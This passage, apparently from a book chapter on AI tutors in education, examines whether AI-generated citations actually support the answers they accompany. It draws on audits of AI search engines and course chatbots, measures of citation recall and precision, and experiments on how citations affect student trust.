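Shapiro and Lindemann distinguish three checks: whether the tutor found the right passage (source selection), whether the citation marker leads to a real passage (citation resolution), and whether the explanation preserves what the passage says (fidelity).

A small audit shows why designers distinguish between whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the answer. An AI agent reviewed CourseChat's replies to ten textbook requests. Every citation led to a real source, so clicking the links alone would have revealed no problems. However, only three replies were fully supported. Four missed evidence that was in the collection, two contradicted their sources, and one was partially supported. The designers chose the requests to diagnose problems, so three in ten is not an estimate of how often CourseChat is right.

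Quoting the source word for word doesn't solve the problem either, because an answer can contain an exact quotation and still mislead a student. The designers tried another model that had to supply exact quotations, which software then checked against the sources. On twelve test cases, nine answers passed the automatic checks, but one of those nine was materially wrong because it presented a qualified benefit of holding cash as a guarantee. The system also withheld an answer to a follow-up question that the materials covered.

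### Citing after the fact

A tutor can also write the answer first and look for a source afterwards. For example, the model might answer from memory that Grampound lost its seats in 1832 under the Great Reform Act. The tutor then searches for pages that match this sentence, finds an encyclopedia article on the Act and attaches a link to it. The student sees a sentence followed by a link, just as she would if the tutor had based the answer on the article.

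In 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot had a "double-check" button that searched the web for content similar to each statement in a response. Google's help page warned that the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used" to write the response. The current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, says that links may include content "related to parts of" the response, which could mean pages that influenced the answer or pages that are only about the same subject.

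Whether the tutor searches before or after it answers matters most when the model's memory is wrong. If the tutor remembers a date as 1832 but reads a slide with the correct date, 1821, before answering, it can correct the mistake. If it writes 1832 first, its search query will include the wrong date, which tends to turn up pages about 1832. A later search can still catch the mistake, but only if the system compares the page with the answer and acts on any conflict. Google's button did a version of this by highlighting a statement in orange when the search found differing content or nothing relevant.

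Adding citations after writing the answer can work quite well if the system checks them. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that write the answer and citations together with methods that add or check citations in a second pass. Human evaluators found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of the second-pass answers, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups included methods with and without retrieval, so this result does not show that reading sources before writing is worse than reading them afterwards. Retrieval made a larger difference than the order. On a fact-checking dataset, adding retrieval raised the citation score of the methods that write and cite together from 27% to 77%.

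I don't think it's wrong in principle to find the reference after writing the sentence. Historians often write from memory and then look up the page number, but good ones change the sentence if it doesn't match the page.

Some tutors mix the two orders. In *AI University* (2025), the prompt for an engineering course assistant gives the model a preliminary "direct answer" and passages from the course. If the model judges the direct answer accurate, it builds on that answer with details and citations from the passages. If not, it is supposed to rebuild the answer from the passages. The course materials can therefore correct a mistake in the direct answer only if the model detects it.

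### Retrieved, cited and ignored

Passages that a tutor looks up before answering can shape the answer, but they don't always do so. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model used. The text alone doesn't show this difference, so they examined the internal signals of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran it on pairs of prompts, one with a relevant document and the other with an irrelevant one, and swapped signals between the two runs to see which ones changed the model's tendency to cite.

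The decision to cite relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. When asked for the capital of Uganda, the model responded partly to the appearance of "Uganda" in both places. Its internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. The study tested one model on simple factual questions, but a model could plausibly cite a page just because it mentions Grampound.

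A different experiment tests the same thing from the outside, by altering the sources. If 1821 were changed to 1803 throughout the history course's materials and the question asked again, a tutor using the materials would answer 1803, while one using its memory would still answer 1821. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) ran this test on six small models with facts from Wikipedia-based questions. The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, which CourseChat also uses, had the highest rate, and 66 of its 70 answers from memory still carried a citation.

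The rate of about one in six answers coming from memory may not apply to CourseChat, because the prompts and materials were different and the rate depended on how strange the false fact was. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date can be reasonable. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the date in the passage and the date from memory, and said that the source seemed wrong. This is better than giving either date alone, and a tutor that did it reliably would be very useful to a student with a misprinted slide.

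A model can also change which source it cites without changing its answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of the answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

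On three Wikipedia-based datasets, the planted words attracted the citation in 9% to 15% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. I read it more narrowly, as the rate at which a citation moves when someone plants words to attract it. Ordinary course materials contain no planted words, but slides do repeat phrases, so a model that matches on wording might cite the wrong slide.

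When a student opens a cited page to check one fact and the page supports the answer, it may not matter much whether the model used that page. It matters more when she doesn't open the page, because a citation is some evidence that the answer is right if the source shaped the answer, but adds much less if the model generated the answer first and then chose a source that resembled it.

### Course materials or the whole web

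In a closed collection, the tutor searches only what a teacher or student has supplied. Teachers may want this for consistency with their course as well as for accuracy. An instructor interviewed for *"Bespoke Bots"* (2026) said that most instructors at his university wanted chatbots to stick strictly to the course materials, with the same terms and definitions. He said a colleague was annoyed that a custom bot used a different symbol for a physical quantity. Students can object to outside material too, as did the Chinese junior-high students who distrusted methods from outside their syllabus.

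The obvious drawback of relying on course materials is that they may not cover a student's question. If the slides never mention Grampound, the tutor has to say so, search elsewhere or answer from its training. CourseChat keeps each course's materials separate and says when it finds nothing suitable. If an instructor has limited the chat to one module and that module has no match, CourseChat can search the rest of the course and say that it did so.

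A closed collection of sources is not always vetted. In Google's Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, the collection is whatever the user uploads. If a student uploads notes in which she mistakenly wrote 1832, the tool may repeat the mistake and cite her notes. According to Google, the ordinary Gemini chatbot can mix public websites, uploaded files and, if the user has connected them, emails and documents. A student would need to notice which kind of source she was looking at.

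An open web search covers much more than the course readings, and a page by a historian of Cornwall might well have the right date. It can also find pages that are outdated, badly written or only loosely related. Students in a closed course know who chose the readings, but on the web they have to judge both whether the page supports the answer and whether it is any good.

### From bare links to quotations

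Precise citations also save students work. A student given only a link to the article on the Great Reform Act has to search a long page for a borough that isn't there. The Trinity tutor's citations point to individual slides, partly by luck, because the default way of splitting the slides produced passages of that size. *BLADE* (2026) describes a tutor that cites excerpts from course readings and gives timestamps for lecture transcripts, so students don't have to replay a whole lecture.

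Some tools quote the source as well as linking to it. According to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, a user can hover over a citation to read the quoted text, and select it to jump to that place in the source. The Moodle tutor lets students expand an answer to see page numbers and document fragments. If the history student's tutor had shown her the sentence it relied on, she might have noticed in a few seconds that it didn't mention Grampound.

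But a short excerpt can leave out the qualification that follows it, as with the advice about cash. It is probably best to show the quotation immediately and give students a quick way to read the text around it. CourseChat keeps its source cards closed until the student clicks, to leave room for the explanation, but a hurried student may not open them.

### Three claims that designers run together

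Designers claim that grounding answers in documents makes them more accurate, that links let learners verify what they read, and that visible sources make the tutor credible. People often treat these as one claim, though each could be true without the others. In *Understand anything with Gemini Notebook* (2026), a leaflet for schools, Google promises "in-line citations to ensure accuracy". A citation can help someone find an error, but adding one doesn't make the sentence true. Ostrowska and colleagues similarly write that RAG reduces the risk of hallucination "by providing verifiable citations", though any reduction presumably comes from basing answers on the retrieved passages.

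The claim about accuracy is plausible, and some designers state it cautiously. O'Regan and Kokaram call the reduction in hallucination "widely purported". *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026), on a university assistant called PeteChat, cites earlier reviews suggesting that retrieval can reduce fabrication by narrowing answers to verified course materials. Researchers could test the claim by putting the same questions to the same model with and without retrieval, and having teachers grade the answers without knowing which were which. They would need to count refusals separately, since a tutor can make fewer mistakes by answering fewer questions. The teachers should grade answers for truth, not just for agreement with the slides, which may be wrong.

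The evidence for the Moodle tutor falls short of this. Its paper promises "hallucination-free" education, but its closing section lists retrieval "fully free from hallucination" as future work. A language model acting as judge gave the tutor scores of up to 0.98 for faithfulness, meaning agreement with the retrieved passages. Eighteen participants, mostly students, rated its resistance to hallucination at 4.44 out of 5. This rating shows that they noticed few hallucinations, but they may have missed others, just as most of the British business students missed an error in their graded coursework.

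*Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* presents references as a way for students to verify explanations against official course content. A good link nearly always makes checking possible, but it is much less certain that students will check, or that they will reach the right conclusion if they do. Later sections cover course records and experiments on both points. A good test would give students both right and wrong answers, with links for some students and not for others, and record what they open and which answers they accept. If links help, students who have them should be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

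Haupt and colleagues suggest that educational tools can gain "vicarious credibility from reliable referenced sources". Researchers can test whether sources raise trust by showing some students answers with citations and others the same answers without them, then comparing their ratings. To find out whether the added trust is deserved, they would also have to vary whether the answers are right and whether the cited pages support them. A group shown real but irrelevant links would be especially informative, because if their trust rose just as much, the credibility would be coming from the appearance of a source.

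*What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) suggests that citations and confidence indicators may help students judge when to rely on an answer. But making answers seem more credible can interfere with that judgment, because students who assume a linked answer has already been checked have less reason to open the link.

### The college-application assistant

EZCollegeApp is an unusually clear example of how evidence that a tool is credible can do little to show that it is accurate. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which suggests answers to questions on college application forms. It draws on the student's documents, such as transcripts and test reports, and on admissions websites, lists of frequently asked questions and forums. Each suggestion comes with citations, and the student has to copy it into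 the form herself.

In a pilot by Liu and colleagues, 89% of evaluators said that the citations increased their trust in the system. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the citations are effective in building trust, and they may well be. But the pilot had ten evaluators, five students and five counselors, so 89% can't be a share of all ten. It may be a share of individual ratings, but the paper doesn't explain the figure.

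The evaluators were also looking at forms filled in for simulated students. One question asked whether the citations made them more confident that an answer was accurate and grounded in "your actual experiences", which they could not judge because the experiences were invented. No group used the system without citations, so the result relies on the evaluators' own accounts of what influenced them. Most importantly, the paper reports no comparison of trust in right and wrong answers. The result could still have been 89% if the citations had made the evaluators trust every suggestion more, including the false ones.

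The automatic test of the citations doesn't fill this gap. It counted a citation as relevant if the answer and the cited passage had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and 92% of citations for one test user met that threshold. Similarity of this kind is a poor test of agreement, as it was with the two dates for Grampound. If an answer gave an SAT score of 1480 and cited a score report listing 1450, the citation would probably still count as relevant.

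Even an answer that agrees perfectly with its source may be wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that colleges change their policies, for example by making test scores optional, and that the system's stored pages can go out of date. An applicant could then find that the stored page supports the answer exactly and still miss a requirement.

A second pilot could address the main question with little effort. The researchers could change a test score or a deadline in some of the suggested answers, leave the citations in place, and see whether the evaluators trusted those answers less.

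## Audits of whether cited sources support the answer

The history student's tutor gave her a working link to a real and relevant article, but the article does not say that Grampound lost its seats in 1832. An audit that checked only for broken links would pass this citation. To interpret an audit's results, readers need to know which of the five main kinds of failure it counts.

| How the citation fails | Example | How a student could notice |
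|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | An invented article on Grampound and the Reform Act | The link fails, or a search for the title finds nothing |
| The link is dead | A real page that has since moved | The link fails |
| The source is irrelevant | A guide to walks near Grampound | Usually from the title |
| The source is relevant but does not support the claim | The encyclopedia article on the Act | Only by reading it |
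| The source supports the claim but is wrong | A website that lists Grampound among the boroughs abolished in 1832 | Only by comparing it with another source |

A student can notice the first three without reading the source, though an invented page and a dead one look the same to her.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes how Claude attributed a false finding to a real paper. In April he asked Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude wrote that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory, and contains no such figure. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his, and he remarks that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. A student who confirmed only that the paper existed and was about poetry would have missed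 the error.

Illingworth adds that AI tools have largely stopped giving him invented references. He now sees them overstate findings instead, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. This is one person's experience, but the 2026 audits are mostly consistent with it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two standard measures of citation support:

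citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose a tutor writes five sentences about the Reform Act, with six citations.

| Sentence | Citations | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The Great Reform Act became law in 1832. | 2 | 2 |
| It abolished dozens of boroughs with hardly any voters. | 1 | 1 |
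| It gave seats to growing towns such as Manchester. | 1 | 1 |
| Grampound lost its seats under the Act. | 1 | 0 |
| Grampound's voters were notorious for selling their votes. | 1 | 0 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 67%. Neither percentage measures whether the sentences are true. The last sentence is true, but it counts against the tutor because the cited page doesn't mention its claim.

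A tutor could do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gave a source only for the first sentence, its precision would be 100% and its recall 20%. Attaching hundreds of pages to every sentence would probably give it high recall but very low precision.

Liu and colleagues count two citations as supporting a sentence when together they support all of it. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, one page might support the first claim and another the second.

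In early 2023, human judges assessed the answers of four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Citation precision tended to be lower where people found the answers more useful. The researchers suspect that some engines copied closely from web pages, which kept the citations accurate but filled the answers with material that didn't address the question.

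In March 2025, the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of whether eight AI search tools could trace a quotation to its source. Researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

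The 60% figure is a poor guide to tutoring, because students rarely ask a tutor to trace a quotation and some of the publishers had blocked the tools' access to their sites. A more relevant finding is that most of the tools gave a wrong article more often than they reported being unable to find the right one.

### Links that go nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether links from ten AI systems opened. Between 5% and 18% did not, depending on the system. The researchers looked for each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of all the links had probably never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates of both failed and hallucinated links in its "deep research"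 mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report.

The paper calls its hallucination rates lower bounds, but they could also be too high, because a real page that went offline before anyone archived it would be counted as invented. Most of the systems tested date from 2025 or earlier.

The share of links that didn't open also varied by subject. In a second test, with three models and questions from 32 fields, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. A student who has learned to trust a tutor's links in one course may therefore trust them too much in another.

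Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links, so that they could replace bad ones before finishing an answer. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, but when the researchers tried a sample of these in a real browser, most existed.

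When developers remove dead links, the remaining problems with a tutor's sources become harder for students to see, because a dead link is the most obvious warning that those sources are unreliable.

### Real papers, badly chosen

Students also use AI tools to find papers for literature reviews. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka and Cristo Leon (2026) tested four widely available tools over sixteen runs. They collected up to 20 papers per run and checked whether each paper's DOI, a permanent identifier, led to the right publication. They also compared the results with the papers a librarian found by searching three databases.

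When the request was in plain language, the tools often returned too few papers and made recurring errors in the records, and their results overlapped little with the librarian's list. Results improved when the tools wrote a Boolean query, which joins keywords with words like AND and OR, for the research database Scopus, but repeating the same search still gave different sets of papers. A list of real papers can therefore still leave out the important ones, and a student who doesn't know the field can't easily tell. Kudelka audited only the search, so the results don't show whether the papers supported what the tools wrote about them.

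Real papers can also be irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026) compares how well several AI research systems write literature surveys. One of them, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. A check for invented references would have missed the irrelevant ones. The paper promotes a rival system, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison.

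### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions with web search. They then checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
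| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Rounded to the nearest percent, 100% of GPT-5.4's links worked. Nearly all led to a page on the right subject, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claim they were cited for. A student who clicked a few links and skimmed the titles would think the citations were much more reliable than they were.

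Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures agreement with the cited page, and a true claim fails if the page doesn't mention it. The method may also understate support because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation wasn't meant to cover. An AI model made the judgments, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of them.

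Both models supported a smaller share of their claims when they were allowed more tool calls, such as web searches. With a limit of two calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's claims had support, compared with 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. A tutor answering a quick question probably works more like the two-call version, so these results are more worrying for a student who asks for a long report than for one who asks for a date.

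Newer models still overstate what sources establish. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models including GPT-6 Astra whether particular research questions had been studied before, as a thesis student might. One question was whether a model could use a handful of people's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol replied that this had been substantially studied, but the paper it cited had tested other privacy settings with much longer histories.

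For questions drawn from 40 new conference papers, the models described a cited paper as answering the question, or coming very close, 43 times, and were wrong in 34 of those cases. That error rate is far too high to generalize, because the questions were new and so unlikely to have a close match. But it does show that even the best models still overstate how well a cited paper answers a question.

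When Zyskind asked the same models to check each paper separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger set of questions adapted from published papers, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and accepted 230 of 245 right ones. On the measure used for Learners A, B and C, that is a discrimination of 81 points (94% of right claims accepted minus 13% of wrong ones). A tutor could run such a check before it shows a link. This is a much better test than asking the tutor whether it is sure, because it compares the claim with the source.

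Models sometimes read evidence that supports a claim but don't quote it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back medical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully established only 37% of its claims. The figure rose to 85% after an AI judge searched the sections the model had read for the missing evidence. Choosing better quotations would fix many of these failures without changing the answers.

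### Why two audits of the same product disagree

Google's AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that appear above its search results, so many students see them without choosing to use an AI tutor. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews. In a 2026 analysis requested by the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi put the figure at about 33%.

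Much of the gap probably comes from how much of each source the auditors read. Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages, while Oumi used only the fragments that Google's links highlighted. If a page states a fact two paragraphs below the highlighted sentence, Xu's team would count the claim as supported and Oumi would not. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), cutting a source down to its opening portion can inflate the unsupported rate severalfold. The questions also differed. Xu's team used trending searches, about half of them on sports, while Oumi used a set of difficult factual questions.

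The lower figure may be off in either direction. Xu's team counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, and a typical overview cites eight pages. A student who opens only the link beside a sentence may find less support than the team did. However, the team excluded social media and YouTube pages, which may have supported some of the claims it marked as unsupported.

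Most of the unsupported claims in Xu and colleagues' audit were missing from the cited sources (7.0% of all claims). One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a site that none of its sources mentioned. The sources contradicted another 2.7% of claims. One overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while a source said it would loop around without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources conflicted with each other. Whether the sources supported a claim had little to do with how credible the websites were, so a link to a respected publisher does not make it much safer to skip reading the page.

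Audits also differ in whether they count claims or whole answers. The overviews in this study averaged about 13 claims, so at a rate of 11% a typical overview would contain one or two unsupported claims. Counting whole answers therefore makes any system look worse. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support. The same study found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

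### Tutors limited to course materials

None of these audits covers a tutor that searches only a course's own slides and readings. Such a tutor should rarely cite a source that doesn't exist, because its software controls which documents the links can point to, but the cited material may still not support the answer. In the small CourseChat audit described earlier, every link worked, but the linked sources fully supported only three of ten answers.

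Shapiro and Lindemann want at least 95% of CourseChat's factual claims to be supported, but have not yet shown that it meets this target. They also tried an automatic detector for answers that contradict their sources. It caught simplified versions of some errors but missed both real errors it was meant to catch. Designers should therefore test such detectors on mistakes their tutor has actually made.

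Other studies of course tutors tend not to measure whether the cited sources support the answers. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* mentions a chatbot for a databases course that was 88% accurate when its developers compared its answers with the course content. But an answer can agree with the course content even when its link points to the wrong slide.

For a better audit, an instructor could take a random sample of 200 cited claims from real student conversations and compare each with the slide it cites. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, so the audit would take less than seven hours.

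### How much a link tells a student

An unopened link is weak evidence that an answer is right, because models also attach links to unsupported answers. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment with altered passages, the four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as when they answered from the passages.

Opening the link and finding the claim there is much better evidence. The answer is then about as reliable as the source, which could be a textbook or an anonymous website. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports evidence from 712 queries about politics, health and the environment that four AI search engines cite AI-generated pages. AI-detection tools make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if one model hallucinates a date on a web page and another model cites that page for the date, the citation will fully support the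 wrong answer.

If a student opens the link and the claim isn't there, the answer may well still be right. In Oumi's analysis, about 91% of AI Overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. This means 52% were correct without full support and at most 9% were wrong without it, so at least 85% of the overviews that lacked full support were correct (52 out of 61). As accuracy improved, the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

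In these figures, an overview counts as lacking full support even if only a side detail is unsupported. A student who finds no support for the main claim has more reason to worry, but she still shouldn't conclude that it is false. She should treat the answer as unchecked and look for a source that addresses it directly. In the Grampound case, that means looking up Grampound rather than relying on the article on the Great Reform Act.

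## Experiments on how citations change reported trust

AI tutors attach links to false answers as well as true ones, so a link that a student has not opened should raise her trust only slightly. Three experiments measured how much citations raise trust. In each, American adults recruited online were randomly assigned to read answers with or without sources, and then rated how much they trusted what they had read. Some participants were no doubt students, but none of the three papers reports their results separately.

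### One citation or five

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In March 2024, each participant typed ten questions of their own into a web page. ChatGPT answered each in up to three sentences, and the participant rated their trust in the answer on a slider from 1 to 10. One group saw no citations, another saw one per answer, and another saw five. The citations were small numbers at the end of the answer, and hovering over a number showed a web address.

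Some participants saw "valid" citations. After ChatGPT had written an answer, the software searched Google for the text of that answer and cited the top results. Nobody checked whether those pages supported the answer, so the citations may not have been valid. Other participants saw random citations, which were web addresses taken from earlier participants' questions. An answer about the distance to the Moon might therefore cite a page about baking.

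Answers without citations got an average trust rating of 7.73, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five 8.17. The gain from a first citation was clear but modest, since individual ratings typically varied by more than two points. It was about as large as the gap between factual and other questions (0.37). The difference between one citation and five was so small that chance could easily explain it.

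Ding and colleagues explain the gain by social proof, the tendency to believe or do something because other people appear to endorse it. A number after a sentence gives the impression that someone else has written the same thing. In this experiment that impression had little basis, because the software added citations to every answer in the citation groups, good or bad. A citation was therefore no evidence that the answer was right, and participants who trusted an answer more because of a citation they had not opened were responding to the website's design.

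Nobody graded ChatGPT's answers either, so the experiment can't show whether citations raised trust in right answers more than in wrong ones. The increase in trust could have been useful or harmful.

### Whether random citations raised trust

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but their tables support a weaker claim. Other researchers could easily quote the abstract as proof that any link increases trust.

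| Comparison | Difference in trust | Reported test |
|---|---|---|
| Valid citations against none | +0.39 | Significant |
| Random citations against valid ones | −0.27 | Significant |
| Random citations against none | +0.13 | None |
| Random citations that people hovered over, against none | −0.18 | Not significant |

The +0.13 comes from adding the two figures above it. Ding and colleagues do not test this difference, although it is the one their abstract describes. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings gives a margin of error of about ±0.2 points, so random citations may have had no effect. The comparison they do test includes random citations only when participants hovered over them. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

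The average rating probably didn't fall by 0.27 points just because people noticed bad citations and marked the answers down. A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until somebody hovered over it, and participants hovered over fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. Ratings for those answers would have had to fall by almost three points to lower the average that much, but the answers with random citations that people hovered over were only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations.

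A more likely explanation is that the 87 people who got random citations happened to be a little less trusting than the 110 who got valid ones. The analysis understates the likelihood of such chance differences because it treats around 3,000 ratings as independent, when each person gave about ten. If stable differences between people accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings, for example, the true uncertainty would be nearly twice what the paper reports. After correcting for this, the benefit of valid citations would probably still be statistically significant, but the gap between valid and random ones would not.

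The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that adding citations raises trust a little. It does not settle whether their quality matters.

### Trust as not monitoring

Ding and colleagues take their idea of trust from the philosopher Annette Baier, who connected trusting someone with not watching over them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, leaves him alone with the car. Philosophers call this "trust as anti-monitoring". On this view, a student who opens every link does not yet trust her AI tutor, even if she rates it 9 out of 10.

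The theory complicates the role of citations. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, use it to ask how explanations could produce trust. Part of their answer, as summarized in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), is that explanations cannot add to trust directly, because using them is a form of monitoring. They can contribute indirectly, by giving someone good reason to stop monitoring. For example, a student might open every slide her tutor cites for three weeks, find the claim there each time, and then check only surprising claims.

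A teacher who adds links so that students will open them and a designer who wants students to relax and accept the answers might both describe their goal as "restoring trust", but the teacher wants students to click more often and the designer wants them to click less. If trust means not checking, only the designer is trying to raise it, at least at first.

Ding and colleagues predicted that people who checked citations would trust the answers less, and they found that lower trust ratings did go with more checking. But they counted hovering the mouse over a citation as a check, and hovering revealed only an address. Participants hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and 83 of the 197 people in the citation groups hovered at least once. Of those who saw five citations per answer, 58% hovered, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of that difference may come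 from accidental hovering, because five citation numbers take up more of the screen than one.

The theory suggests that doubt leads to checking, although the abstract's phrase "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations" sounds as though checking lowered trust. If the history student doubts her tutor's date for Grampound, hovers over the link and rates the answer 6, she might have given the same rating without hovering. A strange answer could also cause both the low rating and the hover. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to choose some participants at random and make them check.

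The paper's closest evidence on this points the other way. Ding and colleagues compared each person's trust ratings on the questions before and after that person hovered over a citation, expecting trust to fall once people saw an address that had nothing to do with their question. They found no significant change, though with so few hovers they could have missed a moderate drop.

### The same text with and without references

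Ding's participants asked their own questions, so they all read different answers. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, removed this variation by collecting nine AI-written answers from Google in January 2024 and using the same text in every condition. Five answers were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The other four covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the effects of climate change.

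The experiment had 4,927 participants, chosen to resemble the US adult population. Of these, 785 saw the answers with clickable references and 814 saw them without. Both groups knew that AI had written the text. After each answer, participants rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five scores.

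References raised this average by 0.09 points, a small effect equivalent to one person in eleven moving up a full point and nobody else changing their rating. References also made participants slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend (by 0.12 points). Since the text was identical, the references must have caused the differences, either by their presence or by what people found when they clicked.

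In Li and Aral's main analysis, the effect on trust looks almost impossible to get by chance. But like Ding's analysis, it treats several ratings from one person as independent. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test. When they reshuffled people among the groups 500 times, a difference this large appeared 3% of the time. The result is still significant by the usual standard, but the evidence is weaker than the main analysis suggests.

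Li and Aral tested whether the quality of the references mattered by replacing a link in some of the answers that the reference group saw. The replacement link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person saw three of these seven answers with a bad link and the other four with valid references. A bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Allowing for the margin of error, the loss was probably at most about 0.05 points, roughly half of what references had added.

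Li and Aral's experiment is better evidence than Ding's that people overlook bad citations, but it covers only some kinds of failure. They swapped only one link per answer, so a person could click on another and find nothing wrong. The result for irrelevant links is based on two answers and is so imprecise that those links could have reduced trust by more than having references increased it. Neither kind of bad link resembles the one in the Grampound case, which led to a relevant page that did not support the claim.

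Two of Google's original answers already contained errors. The one on fighting inflation recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer unchanged. Inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust, along with jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. The citation made people more confident in an answer that was nearly the opposite of good advice, even though the source's title showed the mistake. This is only one answer, but it is the clearest example in these experiments of a citation raising trust in something false.

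The effect of references was larger among people without a college degree. This may matter for students, because Li and Aral's no-degree group includes people with "some college", as most current undergraduates would be classified. But the group also includes many older people who left education long ago, and undergraduates may respond differently from them. The effect did not vary significantly with how often people used AI, so frequent users do not seem to have learned to discount the links.

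### Few people looked closely

Participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page than those who didn't, and made about one extra click for every three pages. Even if every extra click was on a link, most people usually left the references unopened. The extra time shrank after the first three answers. Participants whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer less, although people were looking most carefully then.

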